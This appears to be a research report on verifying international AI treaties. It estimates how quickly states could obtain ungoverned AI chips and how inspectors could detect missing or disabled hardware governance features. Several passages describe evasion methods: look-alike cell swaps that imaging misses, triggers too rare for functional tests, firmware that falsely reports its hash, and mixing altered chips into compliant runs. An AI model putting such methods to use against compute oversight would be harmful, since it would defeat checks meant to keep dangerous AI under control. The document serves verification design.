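Construction alone takes about two years. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared about 635 new chip factories (fabs) built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, with differences between regions:

| Region | Average days |
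|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Plant size made little difference. Plants that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 days in China and 731 in Taiwan. The decade of construction mattered more, at least in the United States, where the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

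A newcomer would probably need longer than these averages. They leave out permits and other preparation. With those included, VerWey puts the typical total at two to four years. The averages also exclude projects that never reached production, and a country with no chip industry is more likely to fail. Foreign companies contributed to China's speed too, since Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run many of its most advanced plants.

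Recent projects have taken closer to four years. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, after a delay that TrendForce put at a year, even though it already had the process, the money and experienced engineers. Rapidus broke ground in northern Japan in September 2023 and started its pilot line 19 months later, almost exactly the Japanese average. But it has been aiming for volume production in 2027, about four years after breaking ground. It also relies on IBM's technology and ASML's EUV machines.

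Tata's plant in Dholera is the best guide for a state that starts with almost nothing. Prime Minister Narendra Modi laid the foundation stone on 13 March 2024, according to Tata Electronics' *Hon'ble Prime Minister Narendra Modi lays the foundation stones for semiconductor fab* (2024). The plan then was to start making 28 nm chips by the end of 2026, DIGITIMES reported. Both the chip technology and the start date have since slipped. *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that the plant would start with 90 nm chips. In September, India's technology minister said he expected the first wafer in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). That would be about four to five years after the ground-breaking, instead of the planned less than three.

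Starting at 90 nm would also matter to a violator, because even the smallest goal in the previous section, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, takes ten times as many chips at 90 nm as at 28 nm.

A new plant also needs foreign help from the start. Tata's manufacturing process comes from Taiwan's PSMC, under an agreement that Tata Electronics (2024) announced in September 2024. Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) reports that Japan's Sumitomo Chemical will supply light-sensitive chemicals, acids and solvents, and that a Malaysian company will install critical systems. If these partners or the foreign makers of the plant's machines suspected a violation and withdrew during construction, the project would probably stop. Yet of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment.

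The state would also need a plant to package its chips. India's CG Semi plant, which packages chips for cars and scooters, took 27 months from ground-breaking to commercial production, according to IANS's *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end* (2026). A state could build a plant like that at the same time as the chip factory, so packaging need not add to the total time. But joining processors to HBM is much harder than packaging car chips.

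### Reaching a useful yield

A new factory's first wafers usually have many defects. If a new line had one defect per square centimetre, only about one in 3,400 dies the size of an H100 would work, by the previous section's yield formula. With 60 dies on a wafer, the factory would get about one working processor from every 57 wafers. If it cut defects to a tenth of that level, 44% of the dies would work.

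The state could avoid much of this problem by designing smaller dies. At one defect per square centimetre, 37% of 100-square-millimetre dies would work. A wafer holds about 613 of them, so about 226 would work, providing as much working silicon as 28 large dies. The state would then have to connect eight times as many chips, and communication between them would slow the training run somewhat. Factories can also rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, which the formula ignores.

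A new team has to control random defects and also get hundreds of process steps to work together. This estimate allows one to two years for a mature process like 28 nm if the company that developed it helps. Without that help, it could take much longer. SMIC has two decades of experience, yet outside estimates still put its yields on its newest process at about a third or lower.

Adding up the stages gives the total:

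- six to twelve months to choose a site, license a process and order machines
- two to four years to build the plant and start production
- one to two years to reach a useful yield
- about a year to make the accelerators, build the servers and get the software working

A state with no fabrication would need four and a half to eight years if its engineers designed the accelerator while the plant was being built. It could then have a 28 nm cluster equal to perhaps 500 to 10,000 H100s. A leading-edge plant might not take much longer if TSMC or IBM helped, but they would be giving the state what the treaty is meant to prevent.

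A state may also build a factory for ordinary commercial reasons and decide to violate the agreement only after the factory opens. The state's breakout time would then be that of a state with trailing-edge fabrication.

### Could a state build a factory in secret?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. But they expect secret factories to become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because smaller and simpler plants would then be enough. They don't calculate how small such a plant could be.

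Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar conclusion about the whole supply chain, which they say "appears very difficult" to build covertly. They point to the small number of plants that make cutting-edge AI chips, fewer than 20, and to critical machines that other countries can track, such as ASML's EUV systems. The work also depends on hundreds to thousands of experts, whose movements governments could follow and any of whom might talk. They think tracking the supply chain could probably prevent secret production for years, but they call their feasibility ratings quick estimates and have low confidence in most of them.

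A normal chip factory would be hard to hide. According to VerWey, a modern plant can occupy hundreds of acres and use about five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. That is about 55 megawatts, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,500 American homes. The plant also needs good transport links and nearby suppliers.

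But a violator could use a smaller factory than normal. At a 60% yield, it could make 100,000 H100-class chips in a year by processing about 230 wafers a month. The smallest goal at 28 nm would take only 280 wafers, or about one a day for nine months. Research laboratories run production lines of about that size. The argument from size is therefore weaker than it looks, and it will weaken further when the threshold for a violation falls.

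The argument from complexity is stronger. A line that finishes one wafer a day still needs at least one of nearly every type of machine in a large plant, and people who can run them all. For the newest chips, that includes an EUV machine. Getting one secretly would be very hard, because ASML is the only seller and, as VerWey notes, ships each machine in 40 freight containers, using 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Older machines would be easier to get secretly, because many companies own them and there is a second-hand market. For a state with no chip industry, a secret leading-edge factory therefore seems close to impossible, while a small secret 28 nm line seems very difficult but possible.

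Even if the state succeeded, its old-node chips would need a larger data centre, which it would also have to hide. For the smallest goal, smuggling 500 H100s would be faster and much easier than building a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplies. If so, the other parties would lose the ability to find secret data centres before the ability to find secret factories.

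Better algorithms could make the slow route more useful by the time it is finished. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, so a capability that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 410. The state could match that computing power with about 8,200 of the hypothetical 28 nm chips, from fewer than 250 wafers.

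That trend might not continue for as long under a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft that restricts research into more efficient training, partly to keep the computing power needed for dangerous AI from falling. States with more chips would benefit from the same algorithms, so the violator would reach an old capability but remain behind them. Its remaining behind matters little if the treaty is meant to keep that capability from existing at all.

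Scher and Thiergart also warn that highly capable AI could create new ways to make chips outside the supply chain that inspectors watch. AI does far more engineering now than when they wrote in November 2024, so their warning deserves more weight.

### A design team without a factory

Some states have skilled chip designers but no factory that can make their chips. The British company Graphcore, for example, designed AI accelerators that TSMC manufactured. A state like this can remove a governance feature from a design as fast as anyone else, but it then has to send the design to a foundry in another country.

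The foundry receives the customer's finished layout and knows who is paying, how large the die is and how many wafers the customer wants. Its engineers could probably recognise an AI accelerator from the large blocks of repeated arithmetic circuits and the connections for HBM.

However, the foundry doesn't normally receive the code that describes what each circuit is for. If a treaty required a security block, the foundry's staff couldn't easily tell from the layout that it was missing, and an inert one would be even harder to spot. They would have no reason to look unless the treaty gave them one.

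The state therefore either needs the foundry to collude or has to deceive it. Collusion would involve many people, from mask making to packaging, and the foundry's government would probably have to approve or choose not to intervene. The two states would then in effect be one violator with leading-edge fabrication. On the central estimates, they would need about eight months to make 100,000 chips of an earlier design and about a year for a revised one. A completely new accelerator would take about a year and a half if the team worked as fast as OpenAI did on Jalapeño, and up to three and a half years at the industry's usual pace.

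Deceiving a foundry has probably worked before, on a large scale. The 2 million dies that Huawei allegedly got from TSMC through front companies would be enough for up to a million Ascend 910Cs. After packaging losses, that is roughly 600,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents, several times the benchmark of 100,000 used here. But Huawei had a stockpile of HBM and could get the dies packaged in China. A state with only a design team would also need a packaging company and a memory supplier, and either might ask questions.

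### Approving designs at the foundry

A treaty could close this route by letting foundries make only approved accelerator designs. The designer would submit the design to experts from several states, who would check that it had a working governance feature. They would then record a digital fingerprint of the final layout, which would change if even one wire were changed. Before making any masks, the foundry would compute the fingerprint of the file it had received and refuse the order if the two fingerprints didn't match.

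Scher and Thiergart propose a similar system, in which a small group of experts from each country reviews the designs under strict security. Inspectors would also test a few randomly chosen chips to confirm that the factory made the approved design. A state with only a design team would then have to get a flawed design past the reviewers or persuade the foundry to break the rules.

The United States already has a weaker version of this, based on the customer and the chip's transistor count rather than on what the circuits do. In January 2025 the Commerce Department told foundries to presume that a logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. A customer can overcome the presumption if it is an approved designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

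The American rule also shows why a treaty would need a cutoff. In 2024 TSMC made almost 12,000 different products for more than 500 customers, and experts couldn't review them all. A cutoff near 30 billion transistors would leave a manageable number of designs to review. It would miss the 28 nm accelerators described earlier, which have far fewer transistors. A cutoff low enough to include them would also include many phone and computer processors.

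For the best chips, the rule has to cover very few companies. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* finds that only TSMC and Samsung run foundries that produce leading-edge chips at scale. Older nodes would be much harder to cover, because many more companies have factories for them and mainland China now has more capacity than Taiwan or South Korea. The rule also depends on the foundry's government enforcing it. A design team can send its orders to any foundry in a state that has left the agreement or never joined.

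### Buying chips from another violator

Buying chips is by far the fastest route. If the supplier has finished accelerators without governance features, the buyer only has to transport and install them. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 12,500 servers needed for 100,000 chips would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or roughly 16 loads for a large cargo plane. Installation takes two to eight weeks on the earlier estimate, so the whole process would take one to three months.

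This assumes that the buyer has a data centre with about 140 megawatts of power ready. A buyer without one would probably wait a year or more for it. The buyer could instead rent computing power in the supplier's country, which would avoid shipping and construction and let it start within days. Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the draft treaty quoted above, restricts cloud access for states outside the agreement.

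Finding a seller would be harder. A supplier has to give up chips it could use itself, and Huawei already can't meet demand at home. Still, 100,000 H100-equivalents are only about six weeks of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. A government might give up that many to help an ally, or to avoid being the only one breaking the rules. A state that never joined the agreement could sell openly.

A state could also acquire chips made before the agreement. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to a particular company. They think most of the rest could be traced with further work, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Almost none of those have strong governance features, and a buyer wouldn't need a manufacturer's help to get the chips.

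The draft treaty is meant to block such sales by tracking new chips from the factory onwards and banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Tracking works only where the producing state allows it, so for states without factories, the outcome depends less on their own promises than on whether every country that makes accelerators complies. If the supplier has to make the chips first, its preparations may also give the other parties more warning than the buyer's actions do.

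### The three kinds of state compared

The times below are for 100,000 H100-equivalents unless the table gives another target. They assume that a data centre is ready and that the state keeps access to the suppliers it needs.

| State and route | Binding constraint | Likely time | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading-edge fabrication** | Wafer processing and packaging; memory for some states | 4 months to a year | How much of the design has to change |
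| **Trailing-edge fabrication:** China | High-bandwidth memory | 6 weeks with today's chips; 9 months if it adopts the features and later drops them | How fast Chinese memory production grows |
| **Trailing-edge fabrication:** 28 nm | Chip design, software and power | 2 to 4 years for 500 to 10,000 H100-equivalents | Whether so small a cluster matters |
| **No fabrication:** builds a 28 nm factory | Foreign machines and expertise | 4.5 to 8 years for 500 to 10,000 H100-equivalents | Whether foreign partners keep helping |
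| **No fabrication:** design team and foreign foundry | A foundry that colludes or is unaware | 8 to 12 months from an existing design; 1.5 to 3.5 years from a new one | How well foundries check designs |
| **No fabrication:** buys finished chips | A willing supplier | 1 to 3 months | Whether all chip-producing states comply |

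## Can inspectors tell from a finished chip whether the feature is there and works?

Inspectors can usually tell whether a governance feature is missing from a finished chip, but proving that a feature works is much harder. A missing security block shows up in photographs of the circuit. A block that doesn't work can still look right, because it may differ from a working one by a few transistors out of tens of billions, or only in its firmware. In the best public tests, researchers found nearly all of the small changes they were looking for, but the chips they tested were hundreds of times smaller than an H100 and made with much older manufacturing processes.

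### What inspectors have to establish

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide the problem into separate checks:

- Does the chip match the layout that the state declared?
- Does that layout match the declared netlist, with nothing added?
- Is the declared design itself free of flaws and backdoors?

A chip can fail any of these checks. If the factory leaves out a licence-checking block, the chip won't match the declared layout. If the designers add a connection to the layout that lets signals bypass the block, but leave it out of the netlist, the layout won't match the netlist. If they include the connection in both files, everything matches, and no one will know the feature is inert unless a reviewer notices the connection.

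Most research covers only whether a chip matches its layout. It deals with hardware trojans, which are deliberate hidden changes to a chip's circuit. It usually assumes that an honest company designed the chip and an untrusted factory made it, so the company can compare the chip with its own design files. Under a treaty, the designer, the factory and the data-centre operator may all work for the same government, so inspectors can't trust the design files either.

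Because an untrusted designer can sign firmware updates, Baker and colleagues think the parties would need a way to revoke its keys. The designer could also understate the chip's speed, which would make estimates of the chip's computing power too low. Inspectors could check the speed roughly by comparing the chip with known ones. For a precise figure, they could work out from the circuit how many operations it performs per clock cycle, then measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

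If inspectors have both the layout and the netlist, comparing them is routine, since chipmakers do it with software before every tape-out. Inspectors could also rerun the design software to see whether it produces the declared layout. But the software may give a different result each time, and it needs a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues cite an Amazon figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design.

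Images can't show whether the declared design is sound. Experts have to read it, try to break it and, where possible, formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that the circuit always behaves as specified. This takes a lot of work and is most practical for small, simple designs, so the small licence-checking circuit in Petrie's security blocks is a far better candidate than a whole GPU.

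Proving that the block is correct still isn't enough, because the block also has to control the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip could contain a well-tested, open-source security module as a decoy. Inspectors would recognise the module and might approve the chip, even though nothing else on the chip depended on it.

### How inspectors take a chip apart

The main way to check a chip against its layout is delayering, which means removing its layers one at a time and photographing each. This destroys the chip. The semiconductor industry already uses delayering to find the causes of faults and to collect evidence for intellectual property lawsuits.

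Inspectors first pick chips at random, so that the state can't prepare special ones for them. How many they need depends on the production run. They remove the package and can then work from either side of the die. From the back, they mill and etch away the silicon until they reach the lowest layer, where the transistors show which standard cells the chip contains. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits, often a single logic gate, that designers pick from a library and place by the million.

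Inspectors working from the front of the chip remove the wiring. Polishing works for the thick upper layers, but some of the lower ones are less than 100 nanometres thick, and technicians can easily polish through two at once. They therefore switch to gentler methods for the lower layers, such as chemical etching or ion beams.

A scanning electron microscope then takes thousands of overlapping pictures of each exposed layer, and software stitches them together. Small errors add up across the chip and distort the combined image, so the software has to stretch and rotate it until it lines up with the layout file.

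The next step depends on whether inspectors have a layout to compare with. If they do, software can check that the image of each cell looks like the type named in the layout. This requires images of only one layer, but it doesn't check the wiring. If they don't have a layout, or want to check the wiring as well, they have to trace the connections through all the layers and rebuild the netlist, which is called circuit extraction. One badly damaged layer can spoil the extraction.

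Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by delayering many copies of a chip at once, each down to a different layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. They use a price of $30,000 for an H100, so 100 copies would cost $3 million. An international inspectorate could afford that, and the microscopes and staff would probably cost more.

### The best public test

Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this kind of inspection in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), using four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Moos had designed the chips earlier, so the team also had the original layout files.

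The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one group changed the layout files instead. It made ten changes to each file, at random positions. Four made it look as if the chip had an extra cell, and six made it look as if one cell had replaced another. The other group, which didn't know where the changes were, photographed the lowest layer of each chip and looked for differences between the photos and the files.

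| Process | Cells | Area | Imaging time | Extra cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The inspecting group found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Someone has to check each of these by eye, which is far less work than checking all 3.4 million cells. Once the images were ready, the software took two to five hours per chip.

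Some of the errors came from the working conditions. Dirt affected 161 cells, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The researchers expected better results from a clean room and from microscopes made for photographing chips.

The test is good evidence that inspectors can find a few changed cells among a million if they have a layout file that hasn't been tampered with. It doesn't cover changes to the wiring, because the group photographed only the lowest layer. The changes in the test were also random, whereas a state would choose the ones that are hardest to see.

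### Some cells look alike

The three misses at 28 nm could have come from poor images or from the cells themselves. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images to find out which.

They recorded the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, instead of comparing whole pictures. They combined up to 50 examples of each cell type into a template, which removed most of the dirt and noise. Their software flagged a cell only if it fitted another type's template better than its own. The method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier study had missed.

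| Process | False alarms for replaced cells, Puschner and colleagues | False alarms, Dorschel and colleagues | Pairs of different cells with identical via patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 136 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 | More than 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 343 | 91 | 5 |

The new method raised many false alarms at 65 nm because it mistook bright blemishes for vias. The older method did better there, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both. For the 28 nm chip, the new method took only about a day on a laptop and two to four hours of human review.

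The last column shows a more serious problem. Some cells do different things but have their vias in exactly the same places, so this method can't tell them apart even in perfect images. The method found every replaced cell in the original test because none of the random changes involved such a pair. Someone who knew which cells look alike could choose a change that the method would miss. Dorschel and colleagues show that a few such changes are enough to disable a security check in a processor design, though they didn't manufacture the processor.

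Similar-looking cells were also much more common at 28 nm. On a scale where 1 means identical via patterns, pairs of different cells with the same width averaged 0.50 at 28 nm, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 at the older nodes. More sensitive imaging can distinguish some similar-looking cells by differences in the silicon's chemical composition, but it would be expensive and difficult to use across a whole chip.

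Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out cells that look identical. When Dorschel and colleagues redesigned a small 28 nm processor without the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs, its area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A treaty could require chipmakers to design every security block this way. A look-alike cell in the finished block would then stand out, because the design would not include the cell it resembles.

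### From 28 nm to modern AI chips

An H100 die is about 850 times larger than the area that Puschner and colleagues imaged at 28 nm. At their speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer. The finest wires on a chip of the H100's generation are also about a third as wide as those on a 28 nm chip, so the images would need roughly nine times as many pixels. Each layer would then take about 31 years, or nearly four months with 100 microscopes.

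This estimate is probably much too high for a well-funded inspectorate, because the researchers weren't using equipment made for speed. Some commercial microscopes scan with dozens of electron beams at once. Baker and colleagues point out that mask-making machines already use 260,000 beams each, although they draw patterns rather than photograph them.

False alarms would also multiply. Suppose an H100 has one cell for every eight transistors, or 10 billion cells. At the newer method's error rate for 28 nm, inspectors would get about 620,000 false alarms. If each took a minute to check, one person would need nearly six years of work to check them all. Software could do much of the checking, but the error rate could be higher on a chip with finer features.

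Inspection becomes manageable if it covers only a security block. One microscope would need about two weeks per layer to inspect a block of one square millimetre, even at the slow speed above. The inspection would produce about 760 false alarms, which one person could check in two days.

It is less clear whether the images would be good enough. Microscopes can already resolve the individual contacts in a 10 nm chip, so resolution isn't an obvious barrier. But thinner layers are harder to remove cleanly. In Intel's newest process, the power wiring is behind the transistors, so inspectors working from the back would have to remove it first.

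Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become even more common at smaller nodes, but they base this on a single 28 nm cell library, so the trend is uncertain. They are still optimistic that their method will work on more advanced chips if vias remain clearly visible and continue to differ between most cells.

Designers have also tried to make layouts that are harder to tamper with. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, totaling 23 chip designers, tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three experts adding hidden circuits. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses the experts could exploit. Careful layout therefore can't replace inspection, even when the designers are honest.

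### Imaging a chip without destroying it

X-rays can pass through a whole chip, so inspectors could in principle image every layer without ruining the chip. The sharpest method is X-ray ptychography. A beam scans the chip in overlapping spots, and software works out the structure from how the X-rays scatter. Combining images from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

In 2024, researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute imaged part of a commercial chip at a resolution of about 4 nm, which is fine enough for modern transistors. But they had to cut out a piece only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. An earlier method from the same institute doesn't require cutting out a piece, but its resolution was about 19 nm. Dorschel and colleagues note that high-resolution X-ray imaging of this kind has so far needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building.

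Speed is the bigger problem. An H100 die contains about 8 million squares measuring 10 micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre) on each side. Even at one minute per square, one instrument would need more than 15 years to image them all. The US intelligence research agency IARPA set up a programme called RAVEN to make chip imaging much faster, aiming to image all the layers in one square centimetre of a 10 nm chip in less than 25 days. A tool that just met this goal would still need about 200 days to image an H100.

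Electron microscopes can show even finer detail. *3D Imaging at the Atomic Scale* (Muller, 2026) describes a three-dimensional view inside a modern device, made with electron ptychography, which holds the world record for microscope resolution. But electrons pass only through very thin slices, so inspectors would have to cut up the chip. They could use this technique to examine a suspicious spot, but not to search a whole die.

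For now, infrared light is a more practical way to examine chips that will stay in use. Silicon is transparent to it, so a camera can photograph the circuit through the back of a die. The images are too coarse to show individual transistors, but they can show whether a large block is in the position shown in the layout. Inspectors could check many chips for a missing block this way, as long as they can get at the back of the die.

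### What functional tests add

A functional test checks what a chip does without opening it. To test a renewable licence, inspectors can give the chip an expired licence, a forged one and one meant for another chip, and confirm that it refuses all three. They can test a usage meter by running a job of known size, and test secure boot by trying to install unsigned firmware. These tests are cheap, most do no damage, and inspectors can repeat them on many chips.

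Tests are also good at finding features that never work. A licence check that accepts everything would be caught as soon as someone tried a forged licence, even if every circuit looked right under a microscope. The decoy that Baker and colleagues describe would be caught too if the chip kept computing after its licence expired.

Tests can't rule out a feature that works under ordinary conditions but switches off in response to a secret signal. A 256-bit input has about 10^77 possible values, so inspectors could try only a tiny fraction of them. Dorschel and colleagues warn that a hidden change can escape any realistic set of functional tests if the condition that triggers it is rare enough. Inspectors can also compare the chip's power use with that of a trusted chip, which may reveal extra activity. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical tests of this kind, but not as a substitute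 for physical inspection.

Inspectors need to check the firmware separately. A chip can report a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware, but Baker and colleagues warn that firmware could be written to report a false one. They suggest that inspectors may have to photograph the memory that holds the firmware, but could photograph only the part with the first code that runs when the chip starts. If the masks fix that code, it should be the same on every chip in the batch. Keys and switches that the factory sets afterwards can differ from chip to chip, so destroying one chip to examine them reveals little about those on the other chips.

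A successful test also applies only to the firmware installed at the time. If the state alone can sign updates, it can disable the feature as soon as the inspectors leave. The parties could prevent this by making the chips reject any firmware that the inspectors haven't also signed, but they would then have to check that this protection works.

How hard a chip is to catch therefore depends on what is wrong with it:

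| What is wrong | How inspectors could find it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The enclosure or guarantee processor is missing | Look inside the server | Easy |
| A large security block is missing from the die | Infrared or microscope images, functional tests | Easy |
| The feature is present but never works | Functional tests | Easy |
| Firmware or factory settings can switch the feature off | Read the memory, control who signs updates | Hard |
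| A few changed cells make the block unreliable | Compare detailed images with the layout | Hard, and sometimes impossible if the cells look alike |
| The declared design has a hidden weakness | Expert review and formal verification | Very hard |

Petrie's distributed design makes it easy to check that the blocks are present but hard to check that they are effective. If half of its 10,000 blocks were missing and inspectors looked at 20 random positions where blocks should be, the chance of finding one at every position would be about one in a million. The 20 blocks would cover less than a hundredth of a square millimetre, so a microscope could photograph them quickly. But inspectors would still have to check the whole chip's wiring for ways around the blocks.

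### Is it enough to inspect finished chips?

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that even a state with extensive resources probably couldn't prove that a finished leading-edge chip complies without destroying it. They say that destroying some chips doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that the remaining chips are identical to the destroyed ones. They also call it "unclear" whether a complete advanced chip can be photographed. They conclude that rival states would have to cooperate in designing and making such chips.

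Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They point to the industry's established methods for reverse engineering, and suggest taking apart a random sample and photographing only the security block if a full inspection takes too long. But they describe delayering and circuit verification as technically ambitious, and list checking a scanned chip against its original design code as an unsolved research problem.

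The two papers agree on more than it first seems. Neither offers a way to prove that a particular chip is sound and then put that chip to use. Both also think that overseeing production would help. (Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI verification, is an author of both.)

Harack and colleagues differ from Baker and colleagues mainly on how much proof is enough. Harack and colleagues worry about cases where one bad chip could break the whole system, for example by letting a spy read confidential data from the chips around it. Random inspection can't prevent that, because the one bad chip probably won't be in the sample. But they accept in a footnote that random inspection might seriously constrain a state that has to modify a lot of hardware. A state that wants 100,000 chips without working governance features is in that position, so Baker and colleagues' approach is more relevant to this violation,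 as long as the bad chips are in the batches that inspectors sample.

They also disagree about how much of the chip inspectors need to see. Photographing only the security block makes the work hundreds of times smaller, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the chip depends on the block. Functional tests can show that it does in ordinary use, but they can't rule out a hidden way around the block. Inspectors would therefore still need to review the whole chip's declared design and check that the factory followed it. The doubts that Harack and colleagues raise are still justified for inert features.

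Harack and colleagues also see secrecy as an obstacle. It is a stronger objection to reviewing design files than to delayering, because a rival can already buy a chip on the market and take it apart, as TechInsights did with SMIC's. Baker and colleagues add that spies have reportedly stolen much of the leading designs already, which may reduce the harm from sharing them, but this is unlikely to persuade the companies whose designs are still secret.

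*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available methods and finds that no single one gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most important chips, and having neutral third parties carry them out. Harack co-wrote the paper, so at least one of the sceptics thinks a combination of imperfect checks could work.

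The parties could make inspection easier by putting the governance feature in a separate chip made with an older process. At 40 nm and above, Puschner and colleagues found every change they were looking for, and designers could avoid the few cells that look alike. A separate chip is easier to leave out, but inspectors can easily see that it is missing. This approach would suit a simple licence check, which needs few transistors. It would be harder for a FlexHEG guarantee processor, which might need a newer process to keep up with the AI chip's data. The AI chip would also have to depend on the separate chip, and inspectors would still need some knowledge of the AI chip's design to confirm that it does.

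## How can inspectors gain confidence in a whole production run?

Delayering destroys a chip, so inspectors can take apart only a sample and have to judge the rest from it. Sampling works well against a state that wants 100,000 chips without working governance features, because even a small random sample will contain many of them. Sampling fails if inspectors can't tell an altered chip from a good one. Overseeing production can make up for some of this weakness, but it exposes trade secrets. The main proposal for reducing both problems is to put the governance feature in a small separate chip that rival states can check together.

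### What a random sample catches

Suppose inspectors examine a share *p* of all chips, chosen at random, and the state has altered *n* of them. Each altered chip has a chance of 1 − *p* of staying out of the sample, so all of them stay out with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of sampling at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in 1,000. If a state has altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 63%. Their footnote mistakenly calls this the chance of "none being sampled". With 10,000 altered devices, the chance of sampling at least one rises to 99.995%. A single altered device would have a 99.9% chance of not being sampled.

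Inspectors also have to recognise an altered chip when they examine it. If they do so with probability *d*, the chance of catching the violation is

1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

With *d* = 0.5, the 63% falls to 39%. The table shows how the result changes with *n* and *d* when inspectors examine one chip in 1,000.

| Altered chips | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.03 | *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 3% | 0% |
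| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 26% | 0% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% | 0% |

Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a violation involving 100,000 chips even if they recognised only 3% of the altered chips they examined.

A state that changes the masks alters every chip printed with them. If *d* is the chance of detecting the alteration in a single examined chip, then for a given *d* the overall chance of detection depends only on how many chips inspectors examine. With *d* = 0.5, examining five chips gives a 97% chance of catching the change. Ansari considers the compromise of a whole production run a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, but it is also easier to detect by sampling.

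The state could make altered chips harder to find by mixing them into a larger compliant run. If a tenth of the chips are altered and *d* is 0.5, inspectors need to examine 59 chips for a 95% chance of detecting an altered one. If only 1% are altered, they need to examine 598. But to hide 100,000 altered chips at 1%, the state would have to make 10 million chips, about half the number in the world at the end of 2025. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the same general point that random sampling finds violations quickly unless compliant items vastly outnumber noncompliant ones.

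Sampling 59 chips is affordable, at about $1.8 million if each chip costs $30,000. At the slow imaging speed used earlier, ten microscopes could photograph one layer of a one-square-millimetre security block on all 59 in about 12 weeks. Aarne and Petrie would save time by running functional tests on the whole sample and photographing only some of the chips.

### When a larger sample doesn't help

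The formula assumes that inspectors' mistakes are independent, so that missing one altered chip doesn't make them more likely to miss the next. That is reasonable if the mistakes come from dirt on a photograph, but wrong if the state has swapped in a cell that looks the same as the original, because inspectors will then miss the change on every chip.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' method always detects a certain change, and a 50% chance that it never does. If 10,000 chips are altered and inspectors sample one in 1,000, their chance of finding the change is about 50%, and doubling the sample would barely raise it. Putting *d* = 0.5 into the formula would wrongly give 99.3%. Inspectors would do better to examine the same chips with a second method that misses different changes.

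If the weakness is in the approved design, every chip matches the design, and *d* is zero for any comparison between them. The state chooses which change to make, so it will prefer this kind. But it has to plan the change before the other parties approve the design, possibly years before it wants to use the chips. Sampling therefore rules out the quick ways of omitting a feature, and a careful state will turn to slower, subtler ones.

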